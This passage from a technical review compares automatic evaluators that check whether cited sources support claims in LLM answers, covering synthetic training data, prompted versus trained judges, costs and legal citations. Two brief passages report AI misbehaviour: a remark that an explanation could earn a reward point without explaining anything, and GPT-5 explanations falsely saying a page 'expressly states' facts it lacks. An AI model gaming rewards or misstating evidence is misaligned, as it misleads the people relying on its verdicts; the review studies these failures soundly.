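AlignScore was originally trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. Adding *MiniCheck*'s 14,000 examples, 0.3% as many, raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 70.4 to 72.7. This suggests that the content of training examples matters more than their number.

Some of the improvement came from the cut-off score for accepting a claim, which is the midpoint of the score range in both results. With a cut-off tuned for each dataset, the original AlignScore gets 72.2 and the retrained one 73.7, so the gain shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.5.

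The cut-off matters much more for MiniCheck-FT5, a Flan-T5 model trained on the same 14,000 examples plus 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset. Without the synthetic examples, its balanced accuracy falls from 74.7 to 59.9. With tuned cut-offs, it falls only from 75.1 to 69.1. The ANLI-only model could rank claims fairly well, but many of its scores fell on the wrong side of the midpoint. More than half of the gain from the synthetic data therefore came from scores better suited to the default cut-off. This still helps developers who have no labelled claims for tuning.

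Either kind of synthetic data alone provides most of the benefit. The score falls to 72.7 without the claim-to-document examples and to 71.5 without the document-to-claim examples. Training on the examples with real articles last gives the best results, possibly because they move the model back towards ordinary prose.

Two simpler methods are to ask GPT-4 for one document that supports a claim and one that doesn't, or to have it insert errors into correct summaries. *MiniCheck* tested both, with 7,000 examples each. The resulting models did poorly on held-out examples from the full procedures, and one did worse than chance. Models trained on either full procedure did better on the other procedure's examples than any existing evaluator in the comparison. The test favors the full procedures, since its examples require the kind of multi-sentence reasoning those procedures were built to teach.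 Still, the results suggest that asking a strong model for "hard" examples is a poor substitute for controlling exactly what the source leaves out.

### Four kinds of support from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph makes that control easier. It is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "directed by" and a person. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a knowledge graph called Freebase to build CAQA, a benchmark of 161,174 examples, about 137,000 of them for training.

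They started with existing questions that came with database queries for finding the answers. They then extended many of the queries so that the answer would depend on more facts. Running a query returns the answer and the facts that lead to it. A program edits those facts, and ChatGPT rewrites the result as a citation. The table shows the edits for one of the paper's questions, which asks who plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You* (Heath Ledger).

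| Category | Edit to the facts | Content of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | None | Heath Ledger plays Patrick in the film |
| Partially supportive | Delete a necessary fact | Heath Ledger stars in the film, in an unnamed role |
| Contradictory | Replace the answer with something of the same type | A different actor plays Patrick |
| Irrelevant | Substitute other facts about the same starting subject | Gil Junger directed the film |

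The edit determines the label, so no model has to judge the finished citation. The program also records whether an answer needs a single citation, a chain of facts from several citations, or facts that identify the answer only when combined.

Judges not trained for the task did badly on partial support. GPT-4 had the highest F1 for that category, at 0.456 with instructions alone and 0.520 with worked examples, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.049. On fully supportive citations, GPT-4's F1 was 0.771 with instructions alone.

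The judges usually mistook partial support for full support. Hu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to keyword matching. In another of their examples, the answer names a video game's soundtrack, but the citation names only the game's designer. Judges often accepted the citation because the game appears in both. This mistake is even easier to make with partial support, since deleting one fact can leave every important name in place, as it does with Heath Ledger and the film.

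After training on CAQA, five open models scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on partial support and between 0.93 and 0.94 overall. Even the 7-billion-parameter models scored far higher than GPT-4, so small models may be able to learn to identify partial support even though untrained judges failed to. But the test examples came from the same generator as the training examples, so a model could do well by recognizing patterns the generator left in the text, as RoBERTa probably did on Yue and colleagues' simulated test.

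A trained evaluator could also learn the benchmark's questionable labels. One printed example, labeled a contradiction, pairs a claim that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons* with a citation saying that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie* in 1987. If these are different works, as they appear to be, the citation doesn't contradict the claim. An untrained judge would be marked wrong for recognizing this, while a trained one may learn to agree with the label.

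Hu, Chen and colleagues had people relabel 300 test examples. Evaluators' scores against the human labels correlated at 0.97 with their scores against the automatic labels. This is good evidence that the automatic labels rank evaluators correctly. It is weaker evidence that individual labels are correct, because a ranking can be right even when many labels are wrong. Similarly, AutoAIS could rank systems well while misjudging many answers.

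Two further tests suggest that much of the skill is specific to CAQA. One used 215 real examples from another benchmark, labelled by hand with the same four categories. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna trained on CAQA scored 0.38 overall, down from 0.93 on CAQA and barely ahead of the AttrScore version of Vicuna at 0.36. Its F1 on partial support was 0.24. A little more training on examples from that benchmark raised its overall score to 0.52.

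The other test also used CAQA, but evaluators judged each fact separately in answers with partially supportive citations, 200 in all. Human annotators found 58% of the facts supported. GPT-4 accepted 84%, consistent with its tendency to overlook gaps. The models trained on CAQA accepted only 18% to 19%, further from the human figure than GPT-4. They could detect partial support but not identify which facts were unsupported, perhaps because single facts looked too unlike the full answers in their training data. Whatever the reason, a developer who wants to show editors the unsupported part of a sentence shouldn't assume that an evaluator can find it because it scores well at detecting partial support.

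The same problem appears in finance, but it is milder. *FISCAL* (2025) describes training the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model further on synthetic financial claims and documents. F1 rose by 19 points, from 67.3 to 86.4, on test data from the same generator. It rose by 11 and 8 points on two outside collections of financial claims, FinDVer and Fin-Fact. These smaller gains are still substantial, and they better indicate what a developer would get.

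### Training on a larger model's reasoning

The evaluators described so far learn only from labels. Since 2025, several projects have also trained small models on explanations written by a larger model, called the teacher.

Seo and colleagues built their ClearCheck evaluator this way, with Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher. To make claims that need several documents to verify, they had a model take a fact from one Wikipedia page, ask a question about it and answer the question from another page. For example, the page on computers mentions programs, which leads to the page on computer programs. Each claim combines facts from the whole chain. Removing one page or changing a detail makes the claim unsupported.

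Adding 25,200 of these examples to 57,000 from ANLI raised overall macro-F1 from 81.1 to 83.8. Most of the gain came from two test sets that need complex reasoning, CoverBench (58.5 to 66.0) and HoVer (75.6 to 81.0). The score on the LLM-AggreFact claims rose by only 0.3 points, so the extra data seems to have improved the evaluator's complex reasoning and changed little else.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, give a more detailed recipe. They started with public data, including ANLI and examples in the style of MiniCheck's two procedures. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its thinking mode, read each document and claim, then wrote its reasoning, a short explanation and a verdict. Three filters removed weak examples:

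- The label filter drops an example if DeepSeek's verdict differs from the label in the original dataset.
- The explanation filter keeps an example only if the explanation makes the correct label more probable to the small model they are about to train.
- The diversity filter groups the examples by meaning and picks a typical one from each group. It keeps a new example only if showing it to the small model makes the correct label more probable for at least half of these typical cases.

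The small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned to imitate the remaining examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. The model wrote several answers for each claim. An answer earned one point for the correct verdict, one for the required format, and one if its explanation led a copy of Llama without this training to the correct verdict. Training then increased the likelihood of answers that scored above the average for that claim.

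| Version of FaithLens | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 56.3 |
| Trained on all 52,000 examples, labels only | 79.1 |
| Full recipe | 86.4 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 |
| Without the imitation stage | 83.4 |
| Without any filters | 81.2 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 |
| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 |
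| Without the reward for explanations | 85.7 |

The most useful comparison is between 79.1 and 86.4, because it separates the effect of the recipe from the benefit of having labels at all. Reinforcement learning and the label filter account for much of the difference. The test has only about 1,200 claims, so the scores in the last three rows are too close to the full recipe's score to show that the parts they test improve the verdicts.

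The explanation filter and the reward for explanations mainly benefit readers. GPT-4.1 gave the explanations an average grade of 90.4 for the full recipe, 83.4 without the filter and 84.7 without the reward. However, an explanation that only states the correct verdict could earn the reward point without explaining anything, because the untrained Llama might repeat that verdict.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, used a shorter procedure to train a much smaller model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning for 30,400 claims and kept the 24,100 where its verdict matched the human label. The trained model had a balanced accuracy of 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above the 77.4 of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But its training claims came from the development portion of LLM-AggreFact, so unlike MiniCheck, it was trained on claims from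 the same datasets as the test claims.

*ThinknCheck* credits written reasoning with most of the result, since the same model trained on verdicts alone scored only 57.5. That score is suspiciously low, because verdict-only training worked well for the AttributionBench models and ClearCheck did equally well with and without reasoning. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the verdict-only model had a balanced accuracy of 21.7, far below the 50 expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the model was trained or how its answers were read. MiniCheck scored exactly 50.0, although Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 89.8 for it on a sample of SciFact. These results are not good evidence that a small evaluator needs to reason in writing.

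Reinforcement learning also worked less well here than in *FaithLens*. It lowered balanced accuracy from 78.1 to 74.2 when applied after imitation, and from 55.7 to 52.6 when applied to the untrained model. The model increasingly accepted any claim that reused the document's phrases. Rao and colleagues trained for 400 steps and rewarded only the verdict and the format. The smaller model, the simpler reward or the short training could explain the difference from *FaithLens*.

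Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic training examples raised accuracy on claims that need a calculation, like the German unemployment subtraction, from 52.2% to 61.0%. Guessing would get 50%. Performance on LLM-AggreFact didn't drop. The model still misjudged almost four in ten of the claims that need a calculation, so a calculator would probably help more than further examples.

### When the teacher is wrong

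A teacher model's mistakes can enter the training data as labels. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim procedure, GPT-4 decides whether each fact is still supported after a sentence is removed from the document. If GPT-4 tends to accept loose paraphrases, the trained model learns to accept them too. ClearCheck also takes its verdicts from its teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, and scores 83.8, compared with 86.5 for the teacher when prompted with worked examples.

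Labels from another source reduce this dependence. *ThinknCheck* uses human labels to choose which of the teacher's explanations to keep. During reinforcement learning in *FaithLens*, the model gets a point for matching the dataset's label, regardless of what DeepSeek would have answered. This may explain why FaithLens scored slightly higher than its teacher, at 86.4 against 84.4. But language models produced many of FaithLens's "ground truth" labels. If the model that produced a label and DeepSeek make the same mistake, the filter keeps the wrong label.

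Filtering by agreement also removes difficult examples. In *ThinknCheck*, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with 21% of the human labels. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but GPT-4o-mini must have misjudged other claims, and the small model never trained on them. Si, Wang and colleagues use a diversity filter to try to counter this problem, but it can only choose among the examples that DeepSeek got right. A developer could instead have people read a sample of the disagreements and return the correctly labelled ones to the training set, with or without an explanation.

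The teacher can also influence the test. Seo and colleagues used four language models, including ClearCheck's teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, to find human labels that might be wrong among 1,749 claims. People reviewed only the claims where at least one model disagreed with the label, and they corrected 117 labels. A wrong label that all four models agreed with stayed in the test. An evaluator trained to imitate one of these models may therefore get credit for repeating its mistakes. FaithLens was tested on the same cleaned data.

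The most direct protection is to check generated labels by hand before training. The people who checked *MiniCheck*'s examples took about 1 minute 40 seconds for each, so one person could label 100 in under three hours. That is enough to distinguish a generator that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 20% of the time, and reading the errors shows whether most of them wrongly accept claims or wrongly reject them.

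## Choosing between a prompted and a trained evaluator

The choice between a prompted judge and a trained evaluator depends on how accurate each is for its price and whether that accuracy holds on claims unlike those in the tests.

### Results from 2024

In 2024, neither prompted nor trained evaluators had a large lead in accuracy. On AttributionBench's in-distribution sets, Li and colleagues measured an average macro-F1 of 73.3 for GPT-4 with a chain of thought. Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 73.6 with no training on the benchmark. After training on it, Flan-UL2 scored 78.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 77.7. On the three out-of-distribution sets, GPT-4 scored 78.9 and the trained GPT-3.5 scored 81.9. Every model did poorly on the specialist questions in ExpertQA, where the best prompted model scored 60.4 and the best trained model scored 61.8.

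On LLM-AggreFact, prompted judges and trained evaluators had similar accuracy at very different prices. According to *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 75.3 and cost $107 for about 13,000 claims. MiniCheck-FT5, a trained evaluator with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 for $0.24. GPT-4 therefore cost almost 450 times as much and scored 0.6 points higher. The most expensive judge, Claude 3 Opus, cost $165 and scored 74.1.

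GPT-4 and MiniCheck-FT5 had similar averages, but their scores differed more on individual datasets. On WiCE, which has claims from Wikipedia, GPT-4 scored 80.4 and MiniCheck-FT5 scored 72.2. On the claims from the 2023 search-engine audit, MiniCheck-FT5 scored 74.6 and GPT-4 scored 67.6. A developer with claims like those in either dataset would have had a clear reason to prefer the evaluator that scored higher on it.

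### How the standings have changed

*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) compares newer models on LLM-AggreFact, combining its own tests with results from the public leaderboard. The table also gives averages without RAGTruth, which was added to the benchmark later, because most models score above 80 on it and the 2024 results don't include it.

| Evaluator | Kind | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
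|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 result | Prompted | 75.3 | |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (770M), 2024 result | Trained | 74.7 | |
| MiniCheck (7B) | Trained | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | Trained | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| HalluGuard (4B) | Trained | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompted | 72.8 | 73.8 |

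The best score on the original ten datasets rose by only 1.5 points. A different model ranks first when RAGTruth is added, so the order of the top models means little. Scores on ExpertQA have barely changed, ranging from 57.5 to 60.9 for the seven newer models in the table.

Model size changed much more. Qwen3-32B has open weights, so a developer can download and run it privately, and it scores higher than GPT-4 did in 2024. Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on modest hardware, and it scores within three points of GPT-4 without any training for the task.

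Training also adds less when the small model is already better. HalluGuard started as Qwen3-4B, and training raised its average score from 73.8 to 75.7. Most of the gain came from WiCE, where the score rose from 68.9 to 80.1, and the 2023 audit, where it rose from 64.8 to 73.6. On one set of news summaries, the score fell from 64.9 to 61.1. Bergeron and colleagues emphasize HalluGuard's 84.0 on RAGTruth, but Qwen3-4B already scored 83.7 there before this training.

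*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) is a newer comparison with a much stronger judge. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development data, 45 from each dataset. Jev falls between the two kinds of evaluator because it takes written instructions, like a prompted judge, but returns only a label and a probability.

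| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | GPT-6 Astra, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| False acceptances, out of 198 | 46 | 28 | 26 |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 | $10.70 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra are almost tied on balanced accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra at low effort. The published totals imply that Jev wrongly rejected about 54 of the 297 supported claims and GPT-6 Astra about 79. A publisher worried about bad citations would prefer GPT-6 Astra, while a team with too few people to review many flagged claims might prefer Jev.

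These scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is worse at the task than GPT-4 was. The sample is different and small, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The prompt also forbade written reasoning, and at low effort GPT-6 Astra used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. Do Rosario and Atef's test shows that an expensive model adds little when used as a quick yes-or-no classifier. It didn't include a prompt that asks for reasoning.

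The most recent AttributionBench results come from Ding and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8 score claims from the four in-distribution sets. Its ROC AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 to 0.88 for MiniCheck. Opus's lowest AUC is well above 0.618, the best result on ExpertQA for any of the eight automatic methods in the study.

That looks like real progress on expert questions, but a second test is less encouraging. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each gave yes-or-no labels to 40 claims from each dataset, and on ExpertQA they matched the human labels only 58% and 63% of the time. Both results can hold because a judge can rank claims well but set the threshold between yes and no in the wrong place. Both samples are small, and Opus returned no usable score for 15% of the claims in the ranking test.

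Across all four datasets, the two models agreed with each other far more (kappa of 0.83) than with the annotators (about 0.47). The models may share a standard for what counts as support that differs from the annotators', or they may make the same mistakes. Either way, a second model's agreement is poor evidence that a verdict matches human judgement.

### Cost and speed

The price of using a leading model has hardly changed. GPT-4's $107 is about $8.20 per 1,000 claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. But the price of reaching GPT-4's accuracy has fallen, because much smaller models now come close to it.

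An evaluator runs once for every claim, and each call includes the source text, so small costs add up. Checking an answer with 30 cited claims would cost about 27 cents with GPT-6 Astra and about a seventh of a cent with Jev. According to the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard page, checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

Trained evaluators are also fast when they return only a label. The $0.24 cost for MiniCheck-FT5 is based on a graphics card at $0.80 an hour, so the whole test took about 18 minutes, or 12 claims a second. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* documentation gives about 200 milliseconds per check for the 7-billion-parameter version on one modern card, which is fast enough to check a sentence before a reader sees it. Trained evaluators that write out their reasoning, as HalluGuard can, lose much of this speed advantage.

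These figures assume that the card is always busy. A card at $0.80 an hour costs $19.20 a day even when idle, enough for about 2,150 verdicts from GPT-6 Astra. At $2 an hour, the break-even point is about 5,400 claims a day. Below the break-even point, running a private trained evaluator all day costs more than using a leading judge. A developer who can wait for results could rent a card for an hour and check the day's claims together.

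Developers can also combine the two. Do Rosario and Atef kept Jev's verdict when its probability was decisive and sent the remaining claims, about a third, to GPT-6 Astra. This scored 74.1 and cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims. But sending a similar share of claims at random did equally well, so the saving came from using the expensive model less often, and choosing the claims by confidence had no measurable benefit. The combination also accepted 19% of unsupported claims, more than GPT-6 Astra alone. Developers considering this approach should test it against random selection as a control.

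### Transfer to new material

Prompted judges seem to transfer more reliably. Ding and colleagues found that the MNLI-trained RoBERTa model fell almost to chance on long answers, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not fall that low on any of the four datasets. MiniCheck was the steadiest of the eight automatic methods. Using it on every dataset lowered ROC AUC by an average of 0.044 compared with choosing the best method for each.

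Choosing by results on other datasets did worse. When Ding and colleagues picked the method with the best average on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, it scored an average of 0.172 below the best method there. Four datasets is a small sample, but a gap that large supports their advice to test candidates on one's own claims.

Language and input length also limit trained evaluators. *MiniCheck* used only English training data and had no human-labelled test set for other languages. Ding and colleagues ran MiniCheck with a limit of 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, so a developer using that setup would have to split a long report into pieces. HalluGuard's base model accepts about 32,000 tokens.

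Long research reports may be harder for existing checkers in general. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own verifier was 83.4% accurate on claims from such reports, 24.9 points above the best traditional fact-checker. But its benchmark tests whether checkers can tell if a claim is true, which can require finding new evidence. The results therefore give little information about how well the same checkers would judge a claim against a page they are given.

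### Eight judges on one research report

A developer who chooses a prompted judge must also choose a model. In July 2026, Leung and colleagues released the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark to test whether that model has to be expensive. The benchmark is one long report on 25 topics, from calculus to penguins. They generated overviews with sources, then edited about 60% of the cited claims to introduce 19 kinds of error, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to irrelevant pages. One edited claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one.

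The report yields 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Each pair needs one label for relevance and one for factual support, making 1,248 decisions. Six language models labelled every pair, and all six agreed on 870 decisions. A human reviewer confirmed those and settled the other 378, of which 115 concerned support. In the final labels, only 18.4% of the claims are supported, or about 115 out of 624.

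Two of the labelling models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested. This gives them an advantage, because a unanimous label matches their own verdict. Leung and colleagues argue that the disputed cases provide an independent check. But on those cases, Opus's F1 for support fell from 0.750 to 0.672, and GPT-5.4-mini, which did no labelling, scored highest, at 0.780. Opus's first place on the full set may therefore be partly due to its role in labelling.

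The table gives each judge's F1 on supported claims and its cost relative to the cheapest judge. The last two columns are estimates reconstructed from the published scores.

| Judge | Support F1 | Relative cost | False acceptances (of 509) | False rejections (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 49 | 15 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 30 | 13 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 1.8 | 49 | 22 |
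| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 2.1 | 25 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 9.3 | 53 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 5.5 | 71 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 14 | 10 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 1 | 12 | 54 |

Price is a poor guide to accuracy among these judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite costs about an eighth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro and has a higher F1. The eight judges' 95% confidence intervals on support all overlap, but that isn't enough to call the judges statistically indistinguishable, as Leung and colleagues do. All eight judged the same claims, so a paired test, which looks only at the claims on which two judges differ, could detect a difference even where the intervals overlap. The judges also clearly differ in the kinds of mistakes they make.

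### Whether judges mainly reject too much

The error counts for only some judges support Leung and colleagues' conclusion that judges assessing support err mainly by rejecting good citations, and that developers should therefore concentrate on making them less strict.

The counts for GPT-OSS-120B follow from two published figures. It has a false negative rate of 0.470, so it rejected about 54 of the 115 supported claims and accepted the other 61. Its F1 of 0.649 then gives the number of false acceptances, FP:

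0.649 = (2 × 61) / (2 × 61 + FP + 54), so FP ≈ 12.

The same calculation for GPT-5.4-mini, with a false negative rate of 0.183 and an F1 of 0.671, gives about 21 false rejections and 71 false acceptances. For the other six judges, F1 and kappa together determine the counts.

Five judges made more false rejections than false acceptances, and three did the opposite. The totals across all eight were close, at about 289 false rejections and 248 false acceptances. The tendency toward false rejection looks stronger in percentages because the benchmark has few supported claims. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims and accepted 14% of the unsupported ones. But loosening its prompt would add to the 71 bad citations it already accepts.

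Leung and colleagues also point out that the judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all the negations. These results are good evidence that the judges detect planted errors, but many of the unsupported claims had no planted error. If the researchers edited 60% of the 624 claims, they left about 250 unedited. Only 115 claims in the whole report are supported, so at least 135 of the unedited ones cite a page that doesn't support them.

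These unedited claims are more like ordinary bad citations. The sentence may be true and the page may be on the right subject, but the page doesn't contain the fact, as in the earlier example of the NPR passage and the Californian petrol price. A judge could catch every reversed cause and wrong date and still accept many unedited claims that their sources don't support. The detection rates for edited claims don't measure how often that happens, which is the figure a developer needs most.

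The proportion of supported claims also affects which judge is best. Suppose 750 of a product's 1,000 citations are supported, about the proportion in the 2023 audit. If the error rates stayed the same, the cheapest judge and GPT-5.4-mini would compare as follows.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the benchmark | 66 | 92 |
| False acceptances in the product | 6 | 35 |
| False rejections in the product | 352 | 137 |
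| Total errors in the product | 358 | 172 |

GPT-OSS-120B makes fewer mistakes on the benchmark but would make twice as many in the product, where it would reject almost half of the good citations. The real rates would probably differ, since most citations in a product don't contain deliberate errors. Still, a developer should adjust a benchmark's error rates to the expected mix of claims before comparing judges.

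### Citations in law

The difference between relevance and support is unusually clear in legal writing. American lawyers often cite a specific page of a court opinion, and other pages of the same opinion discuss the same parties and law. So a citation to the wrong page can look right to an LLM judge that checks only whether the subject matches.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) used this to make errors of graded difficulty. He started with about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs (written arguments submitted by lawyers). He replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or with another from the same document, or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged the citations. In the table, "caught" means the model flagged an altered citation, and "good citations flagged" are false rejections.

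| Court opinions | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of all fourteen | 95% to 100% | 74% to 93% | 37% to 61% | 4% to 44% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92% | 61% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 100% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 81% | 37% | 4% |

The models did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught a high share of the wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged a third of the good citations. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of wrong pages instead of 49%, and flagged 13% of good citations instead of 16%.

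The true catch rates may be somewhat higher, because a legal point can run over several pages and an altered page number sometimes still leads to supporting text. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each dataset, and on average their labels matched the automatic ones 84% to 88% of the time.

When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a sentence with a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time, so a text search would have caught the error. In about two-thirds of all the errors it missed, GPT-5's explanation claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. In one case, the page described competition among Atlantic City casinos, but the explanation cited it for a rule about reading statements in context. A confident explanation is therefore not enough to show that the page supports the claim, and the passage itself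 still needs to be checked.

Verma then told the models to check that quoted words appear on the page, to require support from that page, and to avoid claiming that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. He also added an example of the right case cited at the wrong page. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages the models caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the share of good citations they flagged also rose by 1 to 25 points. He concludes that the prompt made the models flag more citations without making them better at telling bad citations from good ones.

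His numbers can be read more favorably. On court opinions, the average of the share of wrong pages caught and the share of good citations accepted rose for 13 of the 14 configurations. The median change across all 14 was a gain of about four points. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of wrong pages caught rose by 15 points, while the share of good citations flagged rose by only one. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrongly rejected 36% of good citations, up from 12%. Li and colleagues tested general calls for strictness, whereas this prompt lists specific things to check. That may explain why it did more than trade one kind of error for the other.

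Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, tested a judge on generated legal answers instead of altered citations. In their system, one instance of an open 30-billion-parameter model drafts an answer and another checks each claim against its cited passage. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the system's verdicts and agreed on 131. Of those 131, the judge flagged 96 as inadequately supported, 77 of them correctly (precision 0.802), and missed 11 others that it should have flagged (recall 0.875).

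The recall would probably be lower in normal use. Qian and colleagues sampled equal numbers of claims from the system's four verdicts, three of which count as flags, so flagged claims made up about three-quarters of the test. Of the 35 claims the system accepted, 11 (31%) were inadequately supported. If the system flagged only a third of claims in practice, as it does in the one example the paper prints, and its flags and acceptances were right as often as in the sample, it would catch about 56% of the inadequately supported claims.

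The annotators were collaborators on the project, and the result excludes the 17 claims they disagreed about, which were probably among the hardest. They labelled claims that the system had already split, so the test couldn't detect facts lost in splitting. The system's choice among its four labels agreed only weakly with the annotators' choice (kappa of 0.275). The system is more useful for deciding which claims a lawyer should read than for identifying what is wrong with them.

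Both legal studies tested only prompted judges. A law firm considering a trained evaluator would have to run its own comparison.

### Making the choice

For most developers, a prompted judge is easier to start with because it can produce verdicts for a few hundred labelled claims within a day. A trained evaluator is worth adding if it does about as well on the same claims and one of the conditions below favors it.

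| Condition | First choice | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand claims a day | Prompted judge | Compare cheap models before paying for a leading one |
| Tens of thousands of claims a day, or verdicts needed in under a second | Trained evaluator that returns only a label | False acceptances, which similar average scores can hide |
| Text that must stay on private machines | Trained evaluator, or an open-weight judge such as Qwen3-32B | Cost of hardware that may sit idle |
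| Law or another specialist field | Prompted judge with specific instructions, plus a text search for quotations | Labels from specialists, including real citations to relevant pages that lack the fact |
| Languages other than English | Prompted judge | Labelled claims in that language |
| Readers who need explanations | Prompted judge, or a trained evaluator that writes them, such as HalluGuard | Whether the passage it relies on is in the source |

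## Finding the causes of wrong verdicts

Any evaluator will give some verdicts that disagree with the gold labels. Sometimes the model misread the evidence, sometimes it never received the passage it needed, and sometimes the gold label is wrong. Each cause needs a different fix, and an overall score doesn't distinguish between them, so someone has to read the cases.

### How to read the errors

A workable procedure has six steps:

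1. Split the disagreements into apparent false acceptances and apparent false rejections. Draw about 50 of each at random, and write down how many there were in total.
2. Hide the gold label and the evaluator's verdict. Read the claim and exactly the text that the evaluator received, and write down a verdict.
3. Open the full cited page and judge the claim again.
4. Uncover the label and the verdict, and decide what was at fault.
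5. If it was the model, record what it got wrong, using its written explanation if there is one.
6. Have a second person repeat the reading independently.

The table applies step 4 to claims that have the gold label "supported" but that the evaluator rejected.

| Reader's verdict on the evaluator's text | Reader's verdict on the full page | At fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | Model | Change the prompt, the training data or the model |
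| Unsupported | Supported | Input | Provide a longer excerpt or improve the search |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Label | Correct the label |
| Two readers disagree | Two readers disagree | Claim or definition | Clarify what counts as support, or set the claim aside |

For false acceptances, the verdicts are reversed. In the earlier airline example, an excerpt that omits Trippler's concession would lead a human reader to wrongly accept the claim too, so the error would come from the input.

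It's also worth reading a few dozen cases where the evaluator and the label agree, because both can be wrong in the same way and a review of only the disagreements would miss those errors.

### Two error analyses

Yue and colleagues read every mistake that GPT-4 made on AttrEval-GenSearch when prompted without worked examples. They report only percentages, but these match the 36 errors implied by 85.1% accuracy on 242 claims. They also analysed ChatGPT's errors on New Bing's answers. Li and colleagues later read 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made on AttributionBench when it wrote out its reasoning.

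| Cause | GPT-4, New Bing answers | ChatGPT, New Bing answers | GPT-3.5, AttributionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a detail | 30.6% | 13.8% | 66.0% |
| Misread the task or the labels | 22.2% | | Under "other" |
| Failed on numbers or symbols | 13.9% | 6.8% | Under "other" |
| Overlooked the context or didn't judge from the source | 33.3% | 79.4% | |
| Annotators and model had different information | | | 26.8% |
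| Other | | | 7.2% |

The last two columns describe versions of the same model, yet missed details cause 14% of the errors in one and 66% in the other. The prompts, test claims and error categories all differed. If a model accepts a claim whose date isn't in the source, one reader may call that a missed detail and another may say the model ignored the source. The shares are therefore useful for comparing causes within a study but not between studies.

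One of GPT-4's errors was a missed detail. The answer it was checking states that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhoea. GPT-4 accepted the claim, but the printed passage describes one doctor's tomato recipes and gives no date.

In another example, the answer states that Rockstar Games has not officially announced a release date for GTA 6. The source gives a likely date and adds that there is no official confirmation. GPT-4 chose "extrapolatory" because the source didn't confirm an official announcement, but the claim was that there had been none. Yue and colleagues count this as misreading the task.

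In the numerical example, the answer gives the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, and the cited page gives $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the claim because the figures were very close, but the gold label is "contradictory". The label is defensible because the answer attributes an exact figure to a named website, though the 0.16% difference wouldn't matter to many readers. A prompt that states how much rounding to allow would settle whether the judge should accept the claim.

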